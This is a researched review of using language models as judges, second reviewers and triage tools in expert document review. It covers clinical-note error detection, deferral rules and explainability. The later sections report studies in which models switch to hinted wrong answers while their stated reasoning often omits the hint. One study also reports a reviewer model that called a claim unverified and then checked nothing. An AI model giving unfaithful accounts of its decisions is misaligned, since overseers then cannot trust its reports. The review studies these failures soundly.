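Fox and colleagues tested how well model judges detect errors in the clinical notes that AI software drafts from recorded consultations. In published audits of such notes, omissions account for 54% to 86% of the errors. The team's own audit found that all 98 usable notes written by clinicians differed materially from the transcripts. To build an answer key, the team listed the facts that each transcript established and corrected the notes to match. It then made copies with one error each. The main test used 293 copies that lacked a fact and 202 that had a statement added or altered.

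The judge, a model from OpenAI's GPT family, read the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs of the judge and first measured how often each scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight designs' results ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered statements and from 50% to 63% for omissions. A judge that the team already used in production did no better, with 89% on added or altered statements and 52% on omissions.

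In practice, a judge sees a single note and must decide whether to flag it without a clean version for comparison. The design that did best on the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The team tried five remedies.

| Remedy | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | From 1.0–9.6% to 4.7–42.3% | From 1.5–8.9% to 5.7–32.1% |
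| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | From 9.6–42.3% to 1.0–8.3% | From 7.4–32.1% to 1.5–6.5% |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers (best design) | From 4.7% to 8.3% | From 5.7% to 6.5% |
| Add an explicit instruction to report omissions | From 13.1% to 25.6% | 12.1% before and after |
| Let an optimiser rewrite the prompt (tested on new notes) | From 13.0% to 8.4% | 6.4% before and after |

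Most of these changes made the judge flag more or fewer notes overall. Only the explicit instruction helped it find more omissions without raising more false alarms, and even then it missed three-quarters of the omissions and flagged one clean note in eight. Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to catch because a judge can compare an added or altered statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare.

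Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A pipeline that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that followed the same method flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. The team chose both thresholds after seeing results, so these figures may be a little optimistic. Neither method could reliably detect a missing fact if the note restated it elsewhere.

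The poor results partly reflect how the team ran the judges. Fox and colleagues gave the eight designs no chance to reason before answering, to match the cost limits of real systems. Without reasoning, the prompt that later reached 36.9% flagged 23.0% of the notes with an omission and 21.9% of the clean ones. A Google Gemini judge, whose reasoning could not be switched off, flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the clean ones in one design. Stronger judges with more time to reason may well find more omissions, but the Gemini judge was also much better at detecting added or altered statements than missing ones.

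### Omissions in triage

This weakness matters especially in triage, because no one is due to read the documents that the machine wrongly rejects. The clinical result applies most directly when one model writes a summary and a second model checks it. If software had summarised the 2003 complaint about the Saturn Ion as a driver's knee hitting the keys, and left out that the engine cut out three times, everything in the summary would be true, and a judge that looked for false statements would pass it. An expert might have done better, since physicians in the planted-error study caught omissions about as often as other errors, although the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

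The result applies less directly when the second model reads the rejected document itself, because finding something relevant in a text is closer to the kind of check that judges do well. Some models have also had high recall in literature screening when researchers told them to keep doubtful records. An organisation that uses a second model should therefore give it the original document and probably withhold the first model's summary and reasons.

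Fox and colleagues' better methods also suggest asking about each criterion separately, as Mäntylä and colleagues did in software engineering reviews. But a list of criteria covers only what someone thought to include. A pilot's report of a new kind of hazard may match none of the criteria, and a safety agency reads reports partly to discover such hazards.

### When the reviewer does not look

A model that can detect an error may still not look for it. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with short financial briefs, each giving three figures for each of three companies. The figures came from company filings that postdated the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. According to its prompt, a lookup took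 3 minutes and an uncaught error would waste 10 hours.

In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 drafts under different instructions. The results imply that 12 of the drafts contained a wrong figure, a true error rate of 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer that rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred only 3% of the time, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and none on 29 of the 40. It then let wrong figures through in nine drafts, or 22.5% of all the drafts and three-quarters of the defective ones.

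The reviewer was able to correct errors, and did so whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure. Skipping the check was sensible given its instructions, because nine lookups would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of a 10-hour error amounts to an expected loss of 18 minutes. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but seven of the 12 wrong figures still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

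*Counting the Bandages* is a single-author preprint that tests one reviewer model on one task, with planted errors and with costs written into the prompt. A reviewer with no stated costs might have behaved differently. Lijo finalized the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run but did not register them externally. The difference between the two conditions is large.

The easiest remedy is to stop letting the model decide how much to check. With all nine lookups, the reviewer caught every planted error. In document review, ordinary software can send the second model every rejected document and record that it did so. Giving the model the correct error rate would not be enough, because at Lijo's prices, reading rejected documents is worth the cost only if more than one in 200 was wrongly rejected. In the running example the rate is one in 1,882, so a model that knew the rate would skip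 them all.

A second model can also add expense without finding any errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate test, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of its drafts and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long.

### Errors that models share

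Two models trained on similar text may have the same gaps in knowledge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shared ignorance". When the second model can't detect the first model's error, it agrees with the first model, and people can mistake that agreement for evidence of accuracy.

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that used model judges in healthcare, 27 of which used only GPT-family judges. Thirteen studies involved no human experts in validating the judge, and the other 36 involved a median of three. None of the studies tested whether a judge stayed reliable over time. In response, Li and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE, in which they recommend choosing a judge from a different model family than the system it checks, and using panels from several families where errors could affect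 patients.

Li and colleagues also calculate how much a majority vote reduces errors. If three independent judges are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6.1% of the time. (The paper gives 5.7%, which leaves out the cases where all three are wrong.) If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, so using three judges instead of one removes only about a quarter of the errors.

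The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption that Li and colleagues base on a finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. That figure does not apply to document review, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no decision always agree. The relevant figure is how often both models are wrong about the same document. Li and colleagues say that anyone using a panel should measure this on cases that experts have labelled.

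Models from different developers can also make the same errors because they receive the same input. A second model given the same extracted text as the software in Keeling's test would lack the link between an email and its attachment, even if it was trained differently.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, found a similar problem in safety engineering. They asked four models to review assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. The models wrongly criticised some of the evidence because they did not have the documents the cases cited. Across 960 reviews, all four models sometimes overlooked claims with no supporting evidence and sometimes made things up. In the case for a drug infusion pump, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two claims with the same label lacked support, although one of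 them was supported.

Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed, but their study is weak evidence about current systems because the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The study also had no answer key, and one person rated all the reviews. All four models overlooked unsupported claims, so a panel of them would have helped only where some models caught claims that others missed.

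### A model beside two people

The most favourable result comes from adding a model to a human team. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5 separately judge 251 full-text papers for three orthopaedic reviews. A senior researcher settled every disagreement. GPT-5 took under two hours in total and cost less than $6.

The two people disagreed on seven papers, and GPT-5 matched the final decision on all seven. It found 37 of the 39 eligible studies, including one that the people had missed, and correctly rejected three papers that they had accepted. However, it wrongly accepted one paper and rejected two eligible studies that the people had accepted. It seems to have missed one of those two because software had failed to extract the necessary details from the PDF.

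The people caught both of GPT-5's known misses, and GPT-5 caught theirs. This is consistent with people and models making different mistakes, but the study could not have detected a shared miss because Vivekanantha and colleagues assumed that GPT-5 and the people were right whenever they agreed. GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 papers by screening 4,353 abstracts, so any eligible study it rejected at that stage never entered the test.

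The study is therefore good evidence for adding a model to two human readers, at least for a team that can settle the extra disagreements. It is much weaker evidence for removing the human readers, because they caught GPT-5's two misses.

Panels made up only of models can still be useful. Requiring all three models to accept a paper, as Mäntylä and colleagues did, reduces false alarms. To reduce misses, a panel needs the opposite rule, under which any one model can keep a document. The panel also needs members that differ from one another. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, the same judge gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, which helps explain why asking it eight times added little.

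An organisation can test whether a second model makes different mistakes by giving it documents that the first model is known to have missed. If the second model normally finds 95% of relevant documents and the two models' errors are independent, it should find 47 or 48 of 50 known misses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it should find only about 19. Fifty documents are enough to tell these cases apart, but collecting them is difficult. In the running example, finding 50 misses by random sampling would mean reading the whole discard pile, so most would have to come from finished reviews and earlier audits. Experts would have labelled those documents, and they would need to find new misses whenever the first model changed.

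## Which documents should go to the expert

Deferral is a middle course between having experts check every document and having them check none. The software decides the documents it is likely to get right and passes the rest to an expert, so experts spend their time where they are most likely to change a decision. Whether deferral also catches important documents that the software would wrongly reject depends on how the software chooses what to pass on, and on whether an expert can see any of its rejections.

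### The price of a reading

The basic rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each error and to each case the machine declined to decide, then looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the general relation between the error rate and the share of cases the machine declines.

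Let p be the probability that a document is relevant, M the cost of missing a relevant document, F the cost of flagging an irrelevant one, and R the cost of having a human read a document.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reject unread | p × M |
| Accept unread | (1 − p) × F |
| Send to an expert | R |

Under Chow's rule, the machine decides a document only when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of an expert reading. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either type of error costs 1 and a reading costs 0.2. The machine accepts documents above 80% probability, rejects those below 20% and defers the rest to the expert. If a reading cost more than half as much as an error, the machine would never defer, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

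Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful in expert review. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 extra readings and a false alarm as bad as 10, the machine should reject a document only when p, the probability that it is relevant, is below 0.1% and accept it only when p is above 90%. In the running example, one in 1,882 rejected documents is relevant. If every rejected document had that same chance of being relevant, reading them all would be worthwhile only if a miss were worse than 1,882 extra readings, which would take an analyst about 27 to 47 hours.

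The rule assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Small errors are harmless if the estimate stays on the correct side of the threshold, which is easy enough at a threshold of 20%. At 0.1%, the software must distinguish a 1-in-500 chance from a 1-in-2,000 chance, and checking whether it can takes thousands of labelled documents.

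*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends setting the threshold from error rates measured on labelled data when the probabilities are only estimates. It also describes methods that fix the share of cases sent to experts and minimise errors within that limit. These methods suit an organisation that knows how many hours its analysts have but can't quantify the harm of a miss.

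### Modelling the expert too

Chow's rule, as applied above, treats the expert as always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together, using examples of the expert's own decisions. One labels the case, and the other decides whether the machine or the expert should label it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the optimal rule, which is to defer when

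P(expert is right) ≥ P(machine is right)

for the case in question. If the machine is 75% sure about an engineering memo and the available lawyer is right about such memos only 60% of the time, the machine keeps it. Chow's rule, with a reading cost of 0.2, would have sent it to the lawyer.

This version counts all errors equally, which makes it unsuitable for finding rare documents. The machine in the running example is correct on 99.95% of the documents it rejects. An expert who wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant documents would be correct on about 99% of the same documents, so the rule would leave a typical rejection with the machine, even if the expert could recognise 85% of the relevant documents it missed. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a version that weights some errors more heavily than others and limits each expert's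 workload. It predicts whether each member of a team will be right and can be trained on data in which only one member judged each case.

Learning to defer also needs correct labels that come from a source other than the expert. If the expert is scored against their own labels, they are always right, and the rule would defer every document. A team would need documents that the expert has labelled and whose correct labels have been confirmed by someone else or by a later event.

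An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were correct and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. In document review, it would have little to track because feedback on whether decisions were correct is rare.

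### Why exclusions are different

The most common form of deferral in document review sends experts only the documents the machine accepts. In the running example, experts can correct all 4,950 false alarms but none of the 50 misses, because they never see the 94% of the collection that the machine rejects.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, measured the effect of having people check only the articles a model accepted, using articles on cancer trials. GPT-3.5 labelled 1,800 articles and accepted 274, which people then checked. In a random sample of 300 articles, the checking removed all 28 false alarms and raised precision from 45% to 100%. Recall stayed at 92%, because the model had rejected two of the 25 relevant articles and nobody looked at them again. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from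 0.61 to 0.96 solely because precision improved.

If the expert reads only the documents the model accepts, the model needs almost perfect recall. Chen and colleagues refined their prompt until the model found all six relevant articles in a tuning set, and it then found six of seven in a validation set. Thirteen relevant articles are far too few to justify leaving the articles the model rejects unread.

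*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring false alarms to misses, which is that a person will presumably read the false alarms at the full-text stage. If so, exclusion is the only decision the machine makes alone, because a person reviews every document it accepts. The standard for excluding a document should therefore be much stricter than for passing it on. In a privilege review, the dangerous automatic decision is to release a document, so release should have the stricter standard.

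In *Sensitivity, specificity and avoidable workload of using a large language models*, Tran, Gartlehner and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential estimate of how much screening work a model could save. They ran GPT-3.5 on 22,666 citations from five medical reviews and reported a pooled sensitivity of 97.1% and specificity of 37.7%. They estimated that people would have 65% less screening to do if they read only the citations the model kept.

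These figures are inconsistent. A model that rejects only 38% of irrelevant citations can't reduce people's reading by 65%. The model also wrongly excluded 187 eligible citations, a large number when people had passed only 1,485 across all five reviews. The reported sensitivity is most likely the share of the model's exclusions that were correct, which is high for almost any method when relevant records are rare. The confidence intervals support this. For example, the interval around the sensitivity for a review of dairy intake is so narrow that it must be based on thousands of citations, more than people had passed in all five reviews combined.

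GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest. Later systems such as otto-SR were reported to have similar sensitivity while rejecting about 98% of irrelevant records, which left people far fewer of them to read. Researchers also began looking for better ways to choose which decisions a person should check.

### Finding the doubtful cases

The simplest way to choose documents for the expert is to ask the model how sure it is, but language models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. Having the model label some documents "borderline" can work better. In Keeling's test of 1,600 documents, lawyers would have found about one relevant document in every five they read from the borderline group, compared with one in 60 among those the tool marked "not relevant".

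Disagreement between models is another sign that a document should go to the expert. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* used models from DeepSeek and Mistral to screen abstracts independently. People reviewed the disagreements, borderline cases and records without abstracts. This catches cases where one model is wrong, but nobody reads a document that both models confidently reject.

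A classifier separate from the language model can also identify uncertain documents. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) trained one to flag uncertain papers in eight drug reviews. The language model screened more efficiently when it received the classifier's assessment, and providing the assessment only for flagged papers achieved this gain at little extra cost. The experiment tested whether the assessment helped the model, so it doesn't show how much the flags would help a human reviewer.

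A model can also find human decisions that deserve a second look. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend this use because their models flagged studies that researchers had wrongly excluded. One person still reads every document, so none is excluded unread, and the approach saves the second reader's time. The benefit has yet to be measured.

Some researchers who study routing still prefer complete human screening. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that direct work to different models or parts of models. They found that poorly calibrated confidence was a leading problem in choosing between models. In their own review, they used language models to help with the first pass, but two people independently verified all 13,884 records.

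### Confidence from past decisions

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) bases confidence on how experts have ruled on similar cases. Researchers at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb studied 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Whenever a patient's drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new "line" of therapy has begun, because trials often select patients by the number of lines they have had. GPT-5-mini made the first decision on cases that clinicians had already judged.

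The model's labels differed from the clinicians' on 56 of 780 changes, and these errors clustered in a few patterns. Switches to a different drug class made up 63% of the changes but only three of the errors. One repeated two-drug combination accounted for 17 changes and eight errors, and clinicians themselves called it a new line of treatment about half the time.

The method groups changes by whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated. It then estimates the chance that each model decision is wrong:

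1. If clinicians have judged n changes in a group and called a of them new lines, the estimated rate of new lines is r = (a + 1)/(n + 2).
2. The starting estimate of error, π, is 1 − r if the model says "new line" and r if it says "same line".
3. If clinicians have reviewed m earlier decisions of the same kind in that group and overturned e of them, the updated estimate is (e + 4π)/(m + 4).

Suppose clinicians have judged 18 changes in a group and called 17 of them new lines, so r is 0.9. The model had labeled 16 of the changes "new line" and two "same line". Clinicians overturned one of the "new line" labels and both of the "same line" labels. Another "new line" label then has an estimated error of (1 + 0.4)/20, or 7%. Another "same line" label has an estimated error of (2 + 3.6)/6, or 93%, regardless of the model's reported confidence.

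A patient's confidence score is the probability that all of the model's decisions about that patient are right, calculated by multiplying the individual probabilities. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, seven at a time. Their rulings update the estimates and are added to the model's prompt as precedents. Oni and colleagues simulated this on 100 random groups of 100 patients and compared it with other ways of choosing whom to review. Every method received the same kind of precedents. Residual error is the share of all patients who are unreviewed and have at least one wrong decision.

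| Way of choosing patients | Share reviewed to reach 5% residual error | Unreviewed patients fully correct after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Stated confidence did worse largely because the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of the changes. As a result, a patient's score depended mostly on the length of the treatment history.

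Errors had fallen to 5% at the 44.6% point, but this could be measured only because the simulation included the correct answers. A real team would have only the method's own estimate of residual error, which typically reached 5% after 56% of patients had been reviewed. True error was 2.1% by then, so the estimate was safe but required extra reading. With stated confidence, the same estimate didn't reach 5% until 84% of patients had been reviewed.

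This is good evidence that past expert decisions can guide review better than a model's self-assessment, at least in one disease with one inexpensive model. The result may not carry over to searches for rare documents. Clinicians soon learned where the errors were because about 30% of the patients had at least one. Drug lists also divide naturally into groups, unlike emails.

The formula also gives lower error rates than the data can support when errors are rare. If experts checked 1,000 rejections in one group and found no misses, the formula would put the error rate at about one in 250,000. By the rule of three, that result can rule out only rates above about one in 333. A team using the method on a discard pile would need a separate random sample to support any claim about recall.

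### Triage of legal answers

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to decide which AI-written answers about contracts a lawyer should review. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splits an answer into separate statements, tags each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists important omissions. Incorrect statements lower the correctness score, while irrelevant statements and omissions lower the relevance score. An answer does not go to a lawyer if its correctness score is 1 and its relevance score is at least 0.80 on the company's own contracts, or 0.85 on a public dataset.

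About 31% of 870 answers about the company's contracts passed, as did 34% of 150 answers from the public set. Enguehard and colleagues report time savings of up to 50% for the company's contracts and 30% for the public set. The 50% is for the best contract type, and their figures for all nine types add up to a fall from 107 hours to about 74, or 31%. Even that is probably too high, because for the public set they assume that an answer that passed would have taken as long to review as any other, and easy answers are usually quicker.

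When lawyers checked the cleared answers, average correctness was 0.97 or higher for each of the company's contract types and 0.96 on the public set. These scores are only modestly reassuring, because more than 90% of answers were typically fully correct before any triage. The cleared group still contained some errors, even though the judge had given every answer in it a perfect correctness score.

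The choice of judge matters a good deal. Lawyers tagged 24 statements in one set as incorrect, but versions of a smaller model, Claude Haiku, tagged between zero and three before Enguehard and colleagues added training examples of incorrect statements. A judge like that would pass almost every answer on the correctness test, including the wrong ones.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar documents

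Deferral can catch only the errors the software made with low confidence. In the running example, suppose analysts also read the 5,000 rejections with the lowest confidence, and that these contain 35 of the 50 misses. Reading them takes about 70 to 125 hours. The same number of random rejections would contain only two or three misses. The other 15 misses remain among 89,100 unread documents, or one in 5,940. A random sample of 1,500 of those documents would contain none of the misses about 78% of the time.

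More training data does not always fix such errors. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the available features may lack the information needed to decide a case. For example, an email's relevance may depend on an attachment the software never received. A well-designed system would send any email with a missing attachment to the expert, regardless of the model's confidence.

Unfamiliar documents need a different test. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence is mixed, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Logistic regression, common in litigation software, learns how words relate to relevance but not which documents are typical, so it can classify an unfamiliar kind of document with high confidence. A separate filter can compare each new document with earlier ones and send outliers to an expert before the classifier decides. Teams can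 add this filter to existing software and defer a document if either the filter flags it or the classifier is uncertain.

A prompted language model's training text covers almost everything, so it makes more sense to ask whether experts have ruled on similar documents. Evidence-calibrated selection takes this into account automatically. If clinicians have not yet judged any changes in a group, the formula gives an error estimate of 50%, so patients with unfamiliar changes tend to move up the queue. A safety agency could use the same principle to make sure that a report of a new hazard reaches an analyst. But the groups must be narrow enough to separate new hazards from familiar ones, because a new kind of engine failure filed under "engine" would be assigned the same confidence as the old kinds.

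### The queue that remains

Once the software takes the easy documents, the expert's average document is harder. Suppose 700 of 1,000 documents take 30 seconds each and the other 300 take three minutes. Automating the 700 removes 70% of the documents but only 28% of the working time. If an organisation then cut its expert staff by 70%, each remaining expert would have more than twice as much work and would probably start to skim.

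The harder documents also produce more disagreement. On the public contracts in the LeMAJ study, the judge and the lawyers agreed on 72% to 78% of the tags in the cleared answers, but only about half of the tags in the answers left for review. An expert's error rate on ordinary documents may therefore understate their error rate on the deferred ones. To know the accuracy of the whole process, a team has to measure the expert's accuracy on the deferred documents.

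One advantage of a deferred queue is that relevant documents are more common in it. A lawyer reading the borderline group in Keeling's test, for example, would have had regular reminders of what to look for. This may reduce the inattention that comes from confirming thousands of correct rejections.

Analysts who see only hard cases may also lose their sense of what an ordinary document looks like. Adding some randomly chosen documents that the machine rejected to the queue, with its label hidden, would show them some ordinary ones. It would also give each of the machine's confident errors a small chance of reaching a person, and provide the random sample needed to estimate recall.

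## Whether a decision can be explained and contested

Even a good deferral system leaves most documents with a label that no expert has confirmed. If someone later disputes a label, the organisation has to explain it. Defenders of expert review argue that an analyst can give reasons for a decision, but language models now generate fluent reasons for every label too. Whether the model's reasons are good enough depends on who needs them and why.

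### Four kinds of explanation

People use "explainability" to mean at least four different things. Suppose software had rejected the 2003 complaint about a Saturn Ion whose engine cut out when the driver's knee hit the keys.

| Kind of explanation | In the example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the process | The text the software received, the criteria, the model version, the label and the date | Whether the organisation followed its procedure |
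| Cited passage | The sentence about the knee and the keys | Whether the evidence is in the document |
| Stated rationale | "The driver switched the engine off by accident, so there is no defect" | Whether the decision is defensible |
| Causal account | The complaint carried the code for headlight switches, and the software rejected it for that reason | What the software will do with similar documents |

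The rationale fits the passage and sounds sensible, but in this example it played no part in the rejection. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Even a correct citation can be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, counts a citation as faithful only if the answer depended on the cited document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model that can answer without the documents can write its answer first and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

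A court reviewing a disputed search mainly needs the record, because it can read any disputed document itself. An auditor needs the record and, as far as possible, the cause, since the same cause may have led to hundreds of wrong rejections. A colleague who takes over a case can usually work from the passage and the rationale. Someone whose application the software rejected needs to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the result, but a plausible rationale may be wrong about both.

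### An auditable pipeline

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025), in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, describe software that produces the first three kinds of explanation. They tested it on papers that use simulation to study non-communicable diseases across whole populations. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Software splits each paper into overlapping passages of three to five sentences.
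2. For each of four criteria (population, intervention, outcome and study approach), it measures how close a passage's meaning is to the written inclusion rule and to the exclusion rule. It subtracts the second figure from the first.
3. A set of fixed rules turns the result into a relevance score between 0 and 1, taking into account how clearly the passage fits one criterion better than the others. Roughly the top 15% of passages in each paper go forward, if they score at least 0.4.
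4. GPT-4.1-mini reads each of these highlighted passages alongside the criterion. It returns yes, no or maybe, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a short reason. A "no" reduces the passage's weight or flags it as uncertain, but does not exclude the paper outright.
5. Software combines the passage scores for each criterion and includes the paper only if it meets all four.

The log records each passage's location, scores, label and reason. A reader can check that the passage exists and that the reason describes it correctly and fits the criterion. When Mortezaagha and Rahgozar did this themselves, they agreed with the model on 611 of 636 passages (96%). In a pilot with three expert reviewers, the time spent on each paper fell from about 20 minutes to less than one.

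Yet the pipeline marked only eight of the 16 test papers as meeting all four criteria, and it would have left out the other eight even though all 16 belonged in the review. The model's reasons could be sound while the decisions were wrong because it commented on only 636 of the 3,208 passages. For the rest, the log has only scores. A reader who suspects that the software overlooked a decisive sentence has to search the paper for it. The test also included no irrelevant papers, so it can't show how many of those the pipeline would wrongly accept.

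Combining the scores can hide the basis for a decision too. If the passages in a paper have relevance scores μ₁, μ₂ and so on for one criterion, the paper's score is

1 − (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)…

Ten passages that each score 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. A paper can therefore meet a criterion even if no single passage would persuade a reader, unless the team limits the calculation to the strongest passages.

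The confidence score may not help much either. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open-weight models for possible use by government inspectorates. The models had to decide whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. Only two models assigned their own labels probabilities that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones in all three categories. The models wrote an explanation before choosing a label, so the explanation may already have determined the answer, and the probability may show little more than how clearly the explanation was worded. Scores that a model writes out are a different measure, but they also did poorly in Oni and colleagues' cancer study.

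### Whether models' reasons are the real ones

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

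This test can err in both directions. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. A model may also change its answer by chance, and the six models gave the same answer in only 73% to 96% of repeated runs. Chance could explain the paper's surprising finding that removing a cited concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%), because models are probably less consistent on questions they get wrong.

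In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the exact rates depend on how the cases are classified.

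The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for a professor's supposed opinion but only 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. An earlier reviewer's label could similarly influence a document-review model without appearing in its stated reasons, so it is safer to leave such labels out of the prompt.

Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The instructions only required the models to choose an answer, so there was little reason for the final answers to mention the hint. Still, an organisation that logs only the final label and a short reason may be discarding its best evidence of what influenced the decision.

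Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, because any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. When they replaced the whole text of explanations that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the written reasoning had some effect on it. They also sampled explanations repeatedly. One small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning a professor's opinion at least once in 16 attempts when that was the hint, but extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata.

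This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false explanation. It helps an auditor less, because a log normally contains only one explanation, and an incomplete one can leave out the factor the auditor is looking for. Most of the models in these three studies were small or open-weight, so the strongest current systems may do better or worse. On this evidence, an organisation shouldn't present a model's stated reason as the cause of the model's decision unless it has tested that claim.

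### Checking a reason that may not be the cause

A rationale that doesn't reflect how a decision was made can still be useful, because a reader can judge whether it justifies the decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. In document review, a quotation that shows why an email is relevant is easy to check, but a reason for judging an email irrelevant usually isn't.

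An engineer could also have overruled the invented rationale for the Saturn Ion complaint, because a knock from a knee should not be able to shut off an engine. That would have corrected the decision on that complaint, but she would have had no reason to reopen the others filed under the headlight-switch code unless she also knew why the software had rejected this one. A checkable rationale helps a reviewer with the document she is reading, and a causal account also helps her find others with the same problem.

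### Whether experts do any better

Experts don't see their own reasoning clearly either. An analyst may reject a document out of habit or fatigue, then give a respectable reason when asked. Experts also apply criteria inconsistently, like the archivist who labelled the same records differently the second time. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar attribute some of the disagreement over full papers to the papers' often partial and scattered evidence. Software at least leaves a log, whereas many of NHTSA's screeners recorded no reason.

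Defenders of experts can reply that an expert can answer questions, revise the criteria and recognise a case that the criteria did not foresee. Both arguments can be tested on an invented paper about salt and strokes, screened under a simplified version of Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's population criterion. The criterion includes studies of outcomes across a whole population and excludes studies of individual predictions and of subgroups that don't represent the population. The similarity figures are also invented.

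| Passage in the paper | Similarity to inclusion rule | Similarity to exclusion rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "We simulated one million adults matched to the national census." | 0.52 | 0.41 | +0.11 |
| B. "Cutting salt intake by a gram a day would prevent 4,100 strokes." | 0.47 | 0.39 | +0.08 |
| C. "A published equation gave each simulated adult's risk of stroke." | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
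| D. "The equation came from one insurer's members, who were younger and wealthier than average." | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

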